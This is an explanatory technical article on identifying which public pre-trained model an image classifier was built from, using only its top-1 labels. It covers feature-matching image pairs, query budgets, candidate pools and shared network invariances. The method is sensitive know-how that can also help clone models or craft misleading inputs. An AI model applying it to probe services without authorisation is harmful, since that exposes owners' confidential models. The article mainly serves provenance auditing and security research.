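# Identifying the pre-trained teacher behind a transfer-learned classifier from its top-1 labels

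## Teacher models, student models and what a single label can reveal

Transfer learning builds a machine-learning model for a new task by reusing most of a model already trained for another. The existing model is called the teacher, and the new one, made of layers copied from the teacher plus a few newly trained layers, is called the student. The practice is common because few organisations have the data or computing power to train a large network themselves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) report in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* that training Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer image network, took two weeks on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images. Anyone can usually download the teacher, but users often reach the student through an API, an interface that lets outside software send an input and get an answer back. The student's owner need not say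 which teacher it came from, though an outsider may be able to work this out from the answers.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues showed how to identify a student's teacher from the confidence scores that the student assigns to its classes. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, did so for image classifiers using only the label that the student ranks highest. They describe their work as the "first comprehensive investigation" of the threat, which is consistent with the 2018 paper having studied it earlier.

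### How a student comes to contain its teacher

Suppose a shop wants software that sorts product photos into ten categories, such as shoes, slippers, handbags and kettles. It has about a hundred photos of each, far too few to train a large network from scratch. So its developer downloads ResNet18, a public network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The network's last layer turns 512 numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet category. The shop doesn't need those categories, so the developer replaces that layer with one that has ten outputs and random weights, then trains the new layer on the shop's photos.

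The layers that remain from ResNet18 form the feature extractor, which turns each photo into a list of 512 numbers called a feature vector. This vector summarises the shapes, textures and objects the network has detected. The new layer is the classification head, which turns the feature vector into one of the ten product labels. A head can have several layers, but one is enough here. It holds 5,130 trainable numbers, compared with roughly 11 million in the copied part, so the shop's own contribution is less than 0.05% of the finished model.

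Chilamkurthy's *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, part of the official documentation of the PyTorch software library, applies the same procedure to two classes, ants and bees, with about 120 training images of each. With the copied layers left unchanged, 25 passes over the data took 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and the best version labelled 95.4% of the validation images correctly. The ant and bee images are a small subset of ImageNet, so the teacher's features suit them unusually well, and accuracy might be lower on images of a shop's kettles.

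The developer also has to decide what happens to the copied weights during training. In frozen copying they stay exactly as downloaded and only the head learns. In fine-tuning, training also changes some or all of them, starting from the teacher's values. Wang and colleagues compared three settings on four tasks and got these accuracies:

| Student's task | Teacher | Only the new last layer trained | Some copied layers trained too | All layers trained |
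|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face | 98.55% | 98.00% | 75.85% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG16 | 88.27% | 88.22% | 81.72% |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | VGG16 | 62.51% | 96.16% | 94.39% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50 | 43.63% | 92.45% | 95.59% |

The researchers' explanation is that freezing works best when the new task resembles the old one. That fits the face task, since VGG-Face is a face recogniser. It fits the iris task less well, because the teacher there was trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Freezing may have worked better for irises because there were only about 16 training images a person. Lack of data certainly mattered for the face task. When the researchers cut the training set from 90 images a person to 50, a student with two more trainable layers fell to 19.1% accuracy, while the fully frozen version still reached 97.69%.

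A builder with few photos therefore has good reason to freeze the teacher's feature extractor, and in 2018 many software frameworks did so by default. Freezing makes the teacher easier to identify because the student contains an exact copy of the extractor, whereas fine-tuning changes it by a little or a lot.

### The other meaning of "teacher"

"Teacher" and "student" are also standard terms in knowledge distillation, where a small model learns to imitate the answers of a large one, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models in 2006. Hinton and colleagues gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

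The imitation works on scores. A classifier gives each class k a raw score s_k and converts the scores into probabilities. For distillation the conversion includes a "temperature" τ greater than 1, which flattens the result:

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

A photo might have raw scores of 4 for "shoe", 3 for "slipper" and 0 for "handbag", ignoring other classes. Without softening (τ = 1), the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At τ = 4, they become 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. The small model is trained to reproduce the softened probabilities, usually alongside the correct labels, so it learns that this shoe looks rather like a slipper.

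Distillation does not require copying any weights. The small model can have a different design, with fewer layers and different layer sizes, and its owner may never have had the large model's file. In transfer learning, the student contains the teacher's layers, and the identification method depends on this. If two images produce the same feature vector in one network, there is no particular reason to expect them to do so in another network that only learned to give similar answers. The distinction is not absolute, because some forms of distillation also train the small model's inner layers to be more like those of the large one. But the students that Chen and colleagues tested all had copied layers, and their comparison models were trained from scratch, so a positive result from their method is not evidence of distillation and a negative result does not rule it out.

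A single dispute can involve both practices. In November 2026, two US House committee chairmen published a report on Chinese AI models, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen discuss American firms that build products on downloaded Chinese models, which is copying, and allege that Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which is distillation. From here on, "teacher" means only a model whose weights someone copied.

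Other papers use different terms for the same relationship. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) uses "parent" and "child". *Stemma* (2026), which deals with language models that return only text, uses "source" and "suspect". It also defines related models more broadly, to include two deployments of an identical model.

### Why the teacher's identity matters

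A student's builder may want to keep the teacher's identity confidential, partly because choosing a good teacher takes engineering work. An outsider who learns the teacher's name can also download the layers the student copied from it, which make up most of the student. An attacker can use these layers to design misleading images on their own computer, or start from the same teacher when trying to clone the student.

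The owner of a public model may instead want to find the students built from it. Chen and colleagues give the example of owners who do not want their model used in a weapon classifier and need to detect students that break such terms. Someone who runs a student would also want to know if its teacher was published with a flaw, such as a hidden backdoor (a planted response to a secret trigger), because the student may have inherited it.

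Confidentiality and licensing both came up in a March 2026 case, although it involved a language model, not a classifier. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) suggests that Cursor may have kept quiet because the admission would have shown that it could not build a frontier model of its own. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". Moonshot then confirmed that it had authorised the use through a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI, which resolved the licence question.

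According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer inspected the API's responses and found an internal model name containing "kimi", though The Decoder credits Kimi's own employees with the discovery. If a company removes such names from its API responses, an outsider has to work from the model's behaviour.

### Exact scores, perturbed scores or one label

How hard that is depends on how much of the student's output the API passes on. Write S(x) for the full list of scores that the student computes for an image x. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases, which the shoe photo can illustrate:

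- **Exact scores.** The API returns S(x) itself: shoe 0.72, slipper 0.27, handbag 0.01.
- **Perturbed scores.** The API returns S(x) + ε, where ε is a small distortion: say shoe 0.66, slipper 0.30, handbag 0.04. Providers do this to protect privacy, for instance against people who use exact scores to work out whether a given picture was in the training data. The distortion must leave the highest-ranked class in first place.
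- **Top-1 label only.** The API returns arg max S(x), the class with the highest score, and nothing else: "shoe".

The third case is the hardest for a tester. A label from a ten-class student carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and a label from a two-class student carries at most one. A bigger problem is that the label hides small changes inside the network. Scores generally move a little whenever the feature vector does, so a tester who sees them can follow those changes. A tester who sees only the label "shoe" can't tell a score of 0.72 from one of 0.99, because the label changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary, the line where another class becomes the top prediction. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) makes the related point that high probabilities for several classes may indicate that an image is close to such a boundary.

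Researchers also call this hard-label access. *Label Forensics* (2025), a study of text classifiers, defines it as access without confidence scores, probability distributions or raw scores. Chen and colleagues chose this setting because a method that works here will also work in the other two cases. Anyone can read the top label off the scores in the first case, and the distortion in the second doesn't change it.

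### Two classifiers without a common list of classes

Sending the same photos to the student and to each possible teacher and comparing their labels does not identify the teacher, because the student and the teachers use different lists of labels. ResNet18 sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet categories, while the shop's student sorts them into ten kinds of product, and no table translates one list into the other. Where the lists do overlap, agreement is weak evidence of which teacher was used. ImageNet has a category for running shoes, for example, but any competent network will recognize a clear photo of a running shoe, so a match does not show which network the shop copied.

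An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how little carries over from the teacher's output to the student's. They took images with small alterations designed to make the teacher choose a wrong class, and gave them to the students in their four tasks. Fewer than 0.3% of the images caused a mistake. The researchers attributed this to the student's different classification layer, which gives it different decision boundaries. An image that just crosses one of the teacher's boundaries need not be near any of the student's.

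The teacher and student do compute the same feature vector, one step before the label. If F is the copied feature extractor and C is the student's head, the label for an image x is C(F(x)). The head's only input is F(x), so if two different images x and x′ give F(x) = F(x′), the head must return the same label for both, whatever classes it has and whatever data it was trained on. The tester doesn't need to know anything about C or whether the label makes sense.

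Chen and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with a picture of an aeroplane and a second image, optimised on the teacher's downloaded weights to give nearly the same feature vector. The teacher labels both images "airplane", and the student labels both "bird". Although "bird" is wrong, the matching labels are still evidence that the student came from this teacher. If it had come from another teacher, its feature extractor would probably have turned the two images into quite different feature vectors, and the labels would have been more likely to differ.

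One pair of images is not enough to identify the teacher. The optimised image only approximates the target feature vector, and fine-tuning loosens the match further, so even a student of the teacher being tested can give the two images different labels. A student of another teacher can also give them the same label by chance. A two-class student that assigned labels at random would do so half the time, and a ten-class student one time in ten. A tester therefore needs many pairs for each possible teacher and must compare how often the labels match.

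## What the tester must have: access, candidate teachers and other assumptions

To make such pairs, the tester needs a copy of every model that might be the teacher. Using them also requires a student that will label any image it receives. Each fingerprinting pair consists of an ordinary photo, called the probing input, and an optimised image, called the synthetic input. The models that the tester treats as possible teachers form the candidate pool.

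### Conditions for the label-only method

Chen and colleagues' method depends on eight conditions. They state most of them, and the others follow from how the method works.

| Condition | Why the method needs it |
|---|---|
| The API accepts any image | Synthetic inputs can look like noise, so a filter for odd images would block them |
| The tester knows the input size and preprocessing | The feature vector depends on the exact pixels that reach the copied layers |
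| The same image always gets the same label | Random changes could separate the labels of a pair whose feature vectors match |
| The tester can download each candidate's weights | The optimisation has to calculate how each pixel affects the candidate's feature vector |
| The true teacher is in the pool | The method can only name a model for which the tester has made pairs |
| The tester knows how many layers the student copied | The two images have to match at the point where the copied layers end |
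| Training has changed the copied layers little | The tester makes the pairs on the public weights, but the student uses its own version |
| The probing inputs get several different labels | If the student gives every image one label, every candidate appears to match perfectly |

Preprocessing is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues converted all their images to 224 × 224 pixels with 8-bit colour and assumed that the tester knew how the API would treat them. They point out that an API's documentation usually describes the input format, and that other techniques can recover it if not. But documentation that lists the accepted file types may not explain what the server does next. Suppose the shop's API enlarges every image to 256 pixels across and keeps only the central 224. A photo of a shoe would still be recognisable, but a synthetic input is a finely tuned pattern that may no longer give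 the intended feature vector after rescaling.

The labels can also change during a test if the provider adds random noise to incoming images or replaces the model. A tester can check for this by sending a few images at the start and the same ones again at the end. Permission to query the model also matters. Chen and colleagues define the method in terms of an authorised API, and Wang and colleagues, for ethical reasons, did not attack models belonging to Google's customers.

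It is harder to check from outside how much of the teacher the developer copied and how much training changed it. Wang and colleagues expected a tester to learn this from the tutorials that platforms publish. In 2018, Google's tutorial froze everything except the last layer, and its sample code offered no other option. Microsoft's tutorial fine-tuned the whole network by default, and PyTorch's allowed either approach. A tester who knows the platform can therefore make a reasonable guess, but developers can depart from the default. The method becomes less reliable when they have removed more of the teacher's layers or heavily retrained the ones they kept.

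The student and the photos both affect whether the labels vary enough. A classifier trained on handwritten digits might label nearly every photo of an aeroplane or a sofa "1", and two matching labels would then be very weak evidence about its teacher. Photos that resemble the student's own task tend to get more varied labels, so a tester who knows the task should include some. Random noise is a poor substitute because students often put all of it in one class, as Chen and colleagues found.

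The tester does not need the student's training data, the teacher's training data, any confidence scores or the design of the classification head. Chen and colleagues took their probing inputs from a public collection of 1,464 photos that did not overlap with the teachers' or students' training images. They also built three students with different heads for each combination of teacher and task. For the ten-class tasks, the smallest head had one hidden layer of 128 units, and the largest had two hidden layers of 1,024 and 256 units. The tester could use the same pairs against all three students.

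### Assembling the candidate pool

Chen and colleagues built their pool from seven downloaded models. Six came from PyTorch's official collection: AlexNet, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19. The seventh was another AlexNet, from the PyTorchCV collection. They also downloaded GoogLeNet but kept it out of the pool to see what happened when the true teacher was missing. All eight models were pre-trained on ImageNet.

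They included AlexNet twice because a candidate is a particular set of weights. The architecture fixes only how many layers a network has and how they connect. Two organisations that train the same architecture separately will end up with different weights, which produce different feature vectors from the same photo. A pair made on one AlexNet therefore can't be expected to match on the other. The choice of AlexNet can also affect the students' accuracy. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, students with frozen layers from PyTorch's AlexNet averaged 62.35%, while those built on PyTorchCV's averaged 71.39%. Successive releases from one organisation can also have different weights. Wang and colleagues' score-based test could tell apart the versions of InceptionV3 that Google released in December 2015 and August 2016.

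For each candidate, the tester should record where the file came from and its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Chen and colleagues published both for all eight models. Checksums can be used to find identical files with different names, but not files that store the same weights in different formats. The tester also has to decide where the candidate's feature extractor ends. Chen and colleagues used all the convolutional layers of each network, which scan the image for patterns, and for the two VGG models they also included every later layer except the last.

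All of this requires access to the teacher's weights, so an unreleased teacher cannot normally be a candidate. But if a platform offers a private teacher to its customers, Wang and colleagues suggest that the tester could pose as a customer building a student.

### How short the list of public models is now

Wang and colleagues justified a small pool of candidate teachers by arguing that only a limited number of high-quality public models exist for common tasks. Among the platforms they examined, PyTorch hosted six image classifiers for use as teachers, and Google's tutorial used one. Chen and colleagues similarly assumed that the tester had obtained most of the likely teachers from public collections.

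Today's public collections are much larger. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public repositories (each one model's page and files) on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, on 28 February 2026. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing where models came from, puts the total at 2.9 million in July. Many of these are text or speech models, which could not be the teacher of an image classifier, and many others are adaptations of models already on the site.

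Developers also concentrate on a small part of what is available. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, 2,875 different models in all, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) later wrongly attributed the same percentage to only 200 models, which would make a small pool look far more complete than it is. The rest of the downloads are spread widely, and the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads each made up 97.6% of the total.

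Downloads are only a rough guide to how often developers use a model as a teacher. A developer can download a file once and build dozens of students from it, while automated software can download a model repeatedly without anyone using it. Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads the model OPT-125M during its automatic tests. To reduce this distortion, some of their analyses count only downloads from a model's first year. A tester looking for an image classifier's teacher should not copy that rule, because developers may still choose a network as old as ResNet18.

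A count of derived models would be more useful, and it also suggests heavy concentration. Hugging Face reports more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. But such counts depend on developers recording which model they started from, and many don't. The site has a field for this, called base_model, which *modelDNA* describes as optional and unverified. Two audits in 2026 measured how often developers supply the information:

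- *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base_model entry for 29.6% of 1,922,385 models.
- *TensorDex* (2026) found information about the model's family for 25.8% of 2,751,212 repositories. Even in the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none.

A model trained from scratch has no base model to report, so these figures do not mean that developers leave 70% or more of derivations undocumented. The entries that do exist can be wrong because, according to *TensorDex*, users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the model's true origin.

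A model card, the written description that accompanies a model, sometimes names the base model when the metadata field does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) removed the metadata field from 2,055 cases in which the base model was known, 94% of them fine-tuned models, and found that a simple search for model names in the cards still identified the right base in 54.3% of cases. That rate may not hold across the whole site, since *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models have no card. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of model producers and 45.3% of model users named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's origins.

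Better records of which models were adapted from which would let a tester reduce the pool systematically. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees, each starting with a base model. If the trees were complete, a tester could try the base models first, then look only at the descendants of those that matched well. If links are missing, this search could miss the true teacher, which may be an obscure adaptation that nobody has connected to its base.

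### Closed and open pools

A pool is closed if the tester has good reason to believe that it contains the true teacher, for example because a service offers its customers six teachers and no way to upload another. The tester then only has to find the best match. A pool is open if the teacher could be a model outside it, or if the developer might have trained the classifier from scratch. In that case every candidate may be wrong, so the method also needs a minimum score below which it reports no match. Chen and colleagues included such a threshold, but it did not always prevent a wrong answer when the teacher was missing from the pool.

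The 2018 premise is still reasonable for a closed platform, and it partly matches what developers choose in practice. But it no longer justifies limiting the candidates to a handful of well-known models when the developer could have used anything on Hugging Face. *modelDNA* has the same open-ended set of candidates, although it compares weights directly and so needs much more access. Its designers consider a false accusation worse than a missed detection, and they built the tool to withhold a verdict when the evidence is weak. A tester who sees only labels has less evidence and at least as much reason to be cautious.

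The owner of a public model only needs to know whether a particular student came from that model. They still need other candidates for comparison, because a high rate of matching labels means little if unrelated models match just as often. But they can find that their own model matches poorly without testing every possible teacher.

### What a test costs

The tester sends two images for every pair, so the number of queries is:

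$$\text{queries} = 2 \times \text{pairs per candidate} \times \text{candidates}$$

Chen and colleagues identified all their frozen students using 50 pairs of images for each of seven candidate teachers, or 700 queries. With 1,000 candidates, the same test would require 100,000 queries. At one query a second, 700 queries would take about 12 minutes and 100,000 would take about 28 hours. A provider might also notice so many strange images, which is partly why Chen and colleagues wanted to keep the number of queries low.

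The tester can save nearly half of these queries by using the same photos for every candidate. If the student's answers are consistent, the tester needs to send each photo to the API only once. The total then falls from 700 to 400 for seven candidates, and from 100,000 to 50,050 for 1,000.

Making the synthetic inputs takes much longer than sending them, but the tester can do it offline on their own computer. Chen and colleagues ran 30,000 optimisation steps for each image. Wang and colleagues needed about two minutes for 2,000 steps of a similar optimisation on a Titan Xp, a graphics card of that period. At the same speed, 30,000 steps would take about half an hour. The table applies this estimate to pools of different sizes, with 50 pairs per candidate and the full number of queries.

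| Candidates | Queries | Synthetic inputs | Optimisation steps | Time on one 2018 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 700 | 350 | 10.5 million | 7 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 150 million | 3.4 months |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 billion | 2.9 years |
| 2,875 | 287,500 | 143,750 | 4.3 billion | 8.2 years |

These times are probably overestimates for a tester today, because newer cards are faster, a card can process several images at once, and Wang and colleagues' optimisation also had to keep its changes invisible to people. The work also divides easily between machines, because each image is independent. A pool of 1,000 is therefore feasible for an organisation with many graphics cards, but expensive for an individual. A pool that large may also need more than 50 pairs per candidate, because it contains more wrong models that could match well by chance. Chen and colleagues' main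 experiments used only seven candidates, so they don't show how quickly this problem grows.

The tester needs more synthetic inputs and queries if they don't know how many layers the student copied. Chen and colleagues divided each network into blocks, or groups of consecutive layers. ResNet18 has five blocks, MobileNetV2 has 18, and the seven candidates have 56 in total. Making 50 pairs for each block where the copying could have ended would take 2,800 synthetic inputs instead of 350, and sending all the pairs would take 5,600 queries. A tester can reduce these numbers by trying only the last few blocks of each candidate.

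The tester does the offline work only once for each candidate. A pair depends on the candidate's weights and not on the student, so the tester can reuse it on other students. Chen and colleagues tested 126 students built from their seven candidates. Someone who checks many classifiers has to repeat only the queries, provided that the APIs prepare images in the same way. A service that expects a different image size may require new pairs.

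### Choosing which models to test first

The student's release date is the safest basis for a shortlist, because a developer can't build on a model that doesn't exist yet. Of the repositories that Wu and colleagues counted in February 2026, about 734,000, or more than a quarter, had appeared since the start of September 2025. A tester who knows that a student was already running in August 2025 can rule these out, after checking that they are not new copies of older models. The tester needs the date of the student's current version, because its owner may have replaced the model since launch.

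The student's task is a less certain guide to its teacher. A face classifier may well come from a face recogniser, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with VGG-Face. But their iris and traffic-sign students came from a general ImageNet model, and Chen and colleagues used such models for handwritten digits and celebrity photos. The pool of candidate teachers for any image classifier should therefore include the popular general models as well as specialists in the student's subject.

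Automatic filters designed for other purposes can discard the true teacher. Wu and colleagues reduced their 2.67 million repositories to 66,909 by removing recent ones, those smaller than 300 MiB (about 315 million bytes) and those with fewer than two "likes" from users. These filters suited their study of what makes models popular, but the size rule would exclude a repository containing only ResNet18, whose roughly 11 million copied weights take up about 45 million bytes in the usual 32-bit format. Even the reduced list would require 6.7 million queries at 50 pairs per candidate.

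Popularity is most useful for deciding the order of testing. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the site's 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top 100 received 53.4% of those models' downloads, and the top 500 received 79.1%. Extending a pool from 100 to 500 would therefore take five times as much testing and cover another 26% of the downloads. The ranking mixes all kinds of model, with a text model in first place, so a tester should select by task before taking the most popular ones. Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.36, between a model's downloads and its likes, so a shortlist based on downloads will differ from one based on likes. If no candidate matches well, the tester has evidence against those models only and can continue down the list as far as the budget allows.

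## Making pairs of images that only one teacher confuses

The tester makes each synthetic input by running a search on one candidate.

### Computing the second image

Call the photo x and the candidate's feature extractor F. Chen and colleagues look for the image whose feature vector is closest to the photo's:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \lVert F(\tilde{x}) - F(x) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \tilde{x} \le 255$$

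The double bars stand for the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The condition on the right keeps every pixel value within the range an 8-bit image can store.

The search changes the pixels, not the weights. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 pixel values, and software can calculate from the weights how a slight change to each value would change the distance. The search adjusts every value slightly to reduce the distance, then repeats.

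Without the condition, the search could push some values below 0 or above 255. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a substitution from Carlini and Wagner's work on attacking neural networks. They write each pixel value in terms of a new variable w:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{255}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so w can take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 255. Every w starts at 0, which makes the starting image a uniform mid-grey. The optimiser Adam then adjusts w for 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam rarely changes a variable by much more than the learning rate in one step, so a pixel near mid-grey moves by about an eighth of a brightness level per step. Turning it almost white would take roughly 3,000 steps in the same direction.

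The finished image has fractional pixel values, which the tester must convert to whole numbers before sending it. The conversion disturbs the feature vector slightly, and the search may already have stopped short of a perfect match. Chen and colleagues therefore run both images through the complete candidate, including its original output layer, and discard the synthetic input if the two top labels differ. (The tester should also save the image in a lossless format such as PNG, since JPEG compression would alter the pixels again.)

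The tester then generates a replacement. Starting from the same grey image with the same photo would probably produce much the same result, so the tester needs another photo or a different starting point. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) also match feature vectors in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, but they start from random pixels, which lets them make five synthetic images from each photo.

Passing the label check doesn't prove that the match is close enough for the student, whose head has different decision boundaries. For a one-layer head like the shop's, it is possible to say how close is close enough. Suppose class a leads class b by a margin m on the photo, and v_a and v_b are the weights that the head uses to score the two classes. Moving the feature vector by a distance d changes that lead by at most d × ‖v_a − v_b‖₂. Class b therefore can't overtake class a as long as

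$$\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert_2 < \frac{m}{\lVert v_a - v_b \rVert_2}$$

With a margin of 6 and a weight difference of length 3, any distance below 2 is safe. The tester knows neither number, so the best policy is to make the distance as small as possible.

A tester would benefit from applying a stricter acceptance test to each candidate, such as the one in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). That study used similar images to compare artificial networks with human perception. Its test also required the same label, but accepted an image only if it matched the original far better than random pairs of training examples matched each other, on three separate measures.

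### When the candidate is only available through an API

Fu and colleagues removed the need for the candidate's weights in cases where a company offers the candidate as a service returning feature vectors. They estimate the effect of each pixel by trial. With L(x) as the squared distance to the photo's feature vector, they choose S random directions μ, move the image a small amount ε each way along every direction, and combine the results:

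$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{\dim(x)}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{L(x + \varepsilon\mu_s) - L(x - \varepsilon\mu_s)}{2\varepsilon}\,\mu_s$$

Here dim(x) is the number of pixel values. Fu and colleagues used 100 directions per step and 100 steps per image, and made 50 synthetic images for each candidate. That comes to a million queries to the candidate's own API, which they estimated would cost no more than $100. None of these queries go to the student. A model with private weights can therefore be a candidate if its owner sells access to its feature vectors, but not if the service returns only labels.

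### A three-pixel example

Suppose an image has only three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and each of two candidates turns them into two features.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (x₁ + x₂, x₃) | (x₁, x₂ + x₃) |
| Photo (3, 1, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Synthetic input (1, 3, 2) | (4, 2) | (1, 5) |

A student built on A passes (4, 2) to its head for both images, so any head gives them the same label. A student built on B passes (3, 3) for the first image and (1, 5) for the second. If its head outputs "shoe" when the first feature is above 2.5 and "slipper" otherwise, the labels differ and the tester has evidence against A.

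A different head on B might add the two features. It would get 6 for both images and give them the same label, even though the student isn't built on A. This is a false match, and the tester can't prevent it by making a better pair, because (4, 2) and (4, 2) are already identical.

The pair works because A adds the first two pixels. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves A's features unchanged. This is an invariance, a change to the input that does not change the network's output. B has a different invariance, involving the second and third pixels.

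In this example, if the search started from (0, 0, 0), it would arrive at (2, 2, 2), because the first two pixels affect A in the same way and every step would change them equally. The photo's first pixel was higher than its second by 2, but the synthetic input loses that difference because A's features don't depend on it. B's features do, so B turns (2, 2, 2) into (2, 4) instead of the photo's (3, 3).

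### Why the pair usually fails on another network

Real networks have far more invariances than this. ResNet18 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 features. For small changes to an image, the network acts roughly like 512 linear equations, which leaves at least 150,016 independent ways to alter the pixels with almost no effect on the features. Two such networks together impose at most 1,024 equations, so at least 149,504 independent changes have almost no effect on the features of either network.

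Unlike A and B in the toy example, two real networks share many invariances, and some images, including the photo itself, match the photo on both. But nothing steers the search toward such an image, because its objective includes only one candidate network. The search starts from grey and adds only what is needed to match that candidate's features. It leaves out the photo's other information, including details that another network's features depend on.

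Experiments from outside this area of security support the explanation. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a photo so that its features resembled those of an unrelated "guide" photo. They let each pixel value change by at most 10 out of 255, which a person can barely notice. In a test with 100 random pairs of photos, Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier, gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none of them the original photo's label. On several other networks, between 97% and 100% of the altered images got the guide's label.

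The researchers then tested each network's altered images on the others. On average, the other networks misclassified 54% of them, usually as something other than the guide's label. An altered image and its guide correspond to a fingerprinting pair, so most pairs that matched on one network did not match on the others. Sabour and colleagues' limit on pixel changes probably made mismatches more likely, because each altered image still contained nearly all of a different photo, whereas Chen and colleagues' synthetic inputs start from a blank image.

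Feather and colleagues' experiment is closer to the fingerprinting method. The researchers made "model metamers", named after the colour-science term for physically different colours that look identical to people. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a chosen stage of a network responded almost as it did to a natural image. They then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. For all ten standard visual networks in the main experiments, people's accuracy fell towards chance as the researchers matched later stages, while the network used to generate each image still recognised it.

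Feather and colleagues also tested whether networks could recognise each other's metamers. The 28 other visual models generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50. They concluded that networks have "idiosyncratic invariances", meaning invariances specific to one model. The identification method depends on this property. Their test differs slightly from a tester's, since it counts whether a network gives the metamer the correct category, whereas a tester counts whether the student gives both images the same label, right or wrong.

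Across 219 stages of visual models, how well people recognised a metamer closely tracked how well other networks did. A tester can therefore check a synthetic input informally by looking at it. If it still looks like the original photo, it will probably match the photo on other teachers too, so the pair is of little use.

The search method also affects how many networks a pair fools. Feather and colleagues added a term that favours smooth images, a common way to make feature visualisations look more natural, and people recognised the resulting metamers more easily. Given the link between human and network recognition, smoothing would probably make a fingerprinting pair less specific to its candidate. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images from a gradient-free search. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the gradient-free images far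 more often, even though those images were further from the original photo. A synthetic input can therefore look very different from the photo and still match it on many networks.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) gives direct evidence that networks share some invariances. Late-layer metamers made on a single network were again unrecognisable, but switching the search between several networks every few steps could produce natural-looking, recognisable images. A tester wants pairs that only one teacher confuses, so each search should use only one candidate.

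### Whether more similar networks share more invariances

If today's networks share more invariances than those of 2022 did, pairs will match on the wrong teacher more often. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to measure shared invariances. It uses one network to make synthetic images, as a tester would, then compares how a second network represents the originals and the synthetic images. A score of 1 means the second network represents both sets in the same way.

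They compared this score, STIR, with CKA, a standard similarity measure that compares two networks on ordinary images only. The table gives their results for pairs of ResNet18s trained on CIFAR10 from different random starting weights. Half of the networks received adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

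| Network that made the images | Network that received them | CKA | STIR | Synthetic images given the same label by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 0.536 | 0.41 | 14% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 0.536 | 0.51 | 56% |

The first row matters most to a tester. Two networks with the same architecture and training data looked almost identical on ordinary images, but agreed on only about a third to a half of the synthetic ones. The photos came from the training set, which both networks probably labelled almost perfectly, so the agreement rate on synthetic images is also roughly how often a fingerprinting pair would match on the wrong network. Random labelling would produce a match 10% of the time. Such pairs can therefore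 distinguish the two networks, but the tester would need enough of them to tell a match rate of perhaps 50% from one near 100%.

Two adversarially trained networks agreed on about 90% of the synthetic images, which would leave a tester few images that distinguish them. Ordinary networks agreed with 56% of the images made on an adversarially trained one, against 14% the other way round. Pairs made on an adversarially trained candidate are therefore likely to match more often on unrelated students. Feather and colleagues found the same tendency in larger networks, where other models recognised metamers from adversarially trained models more easily. They infer that such training removes some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances.

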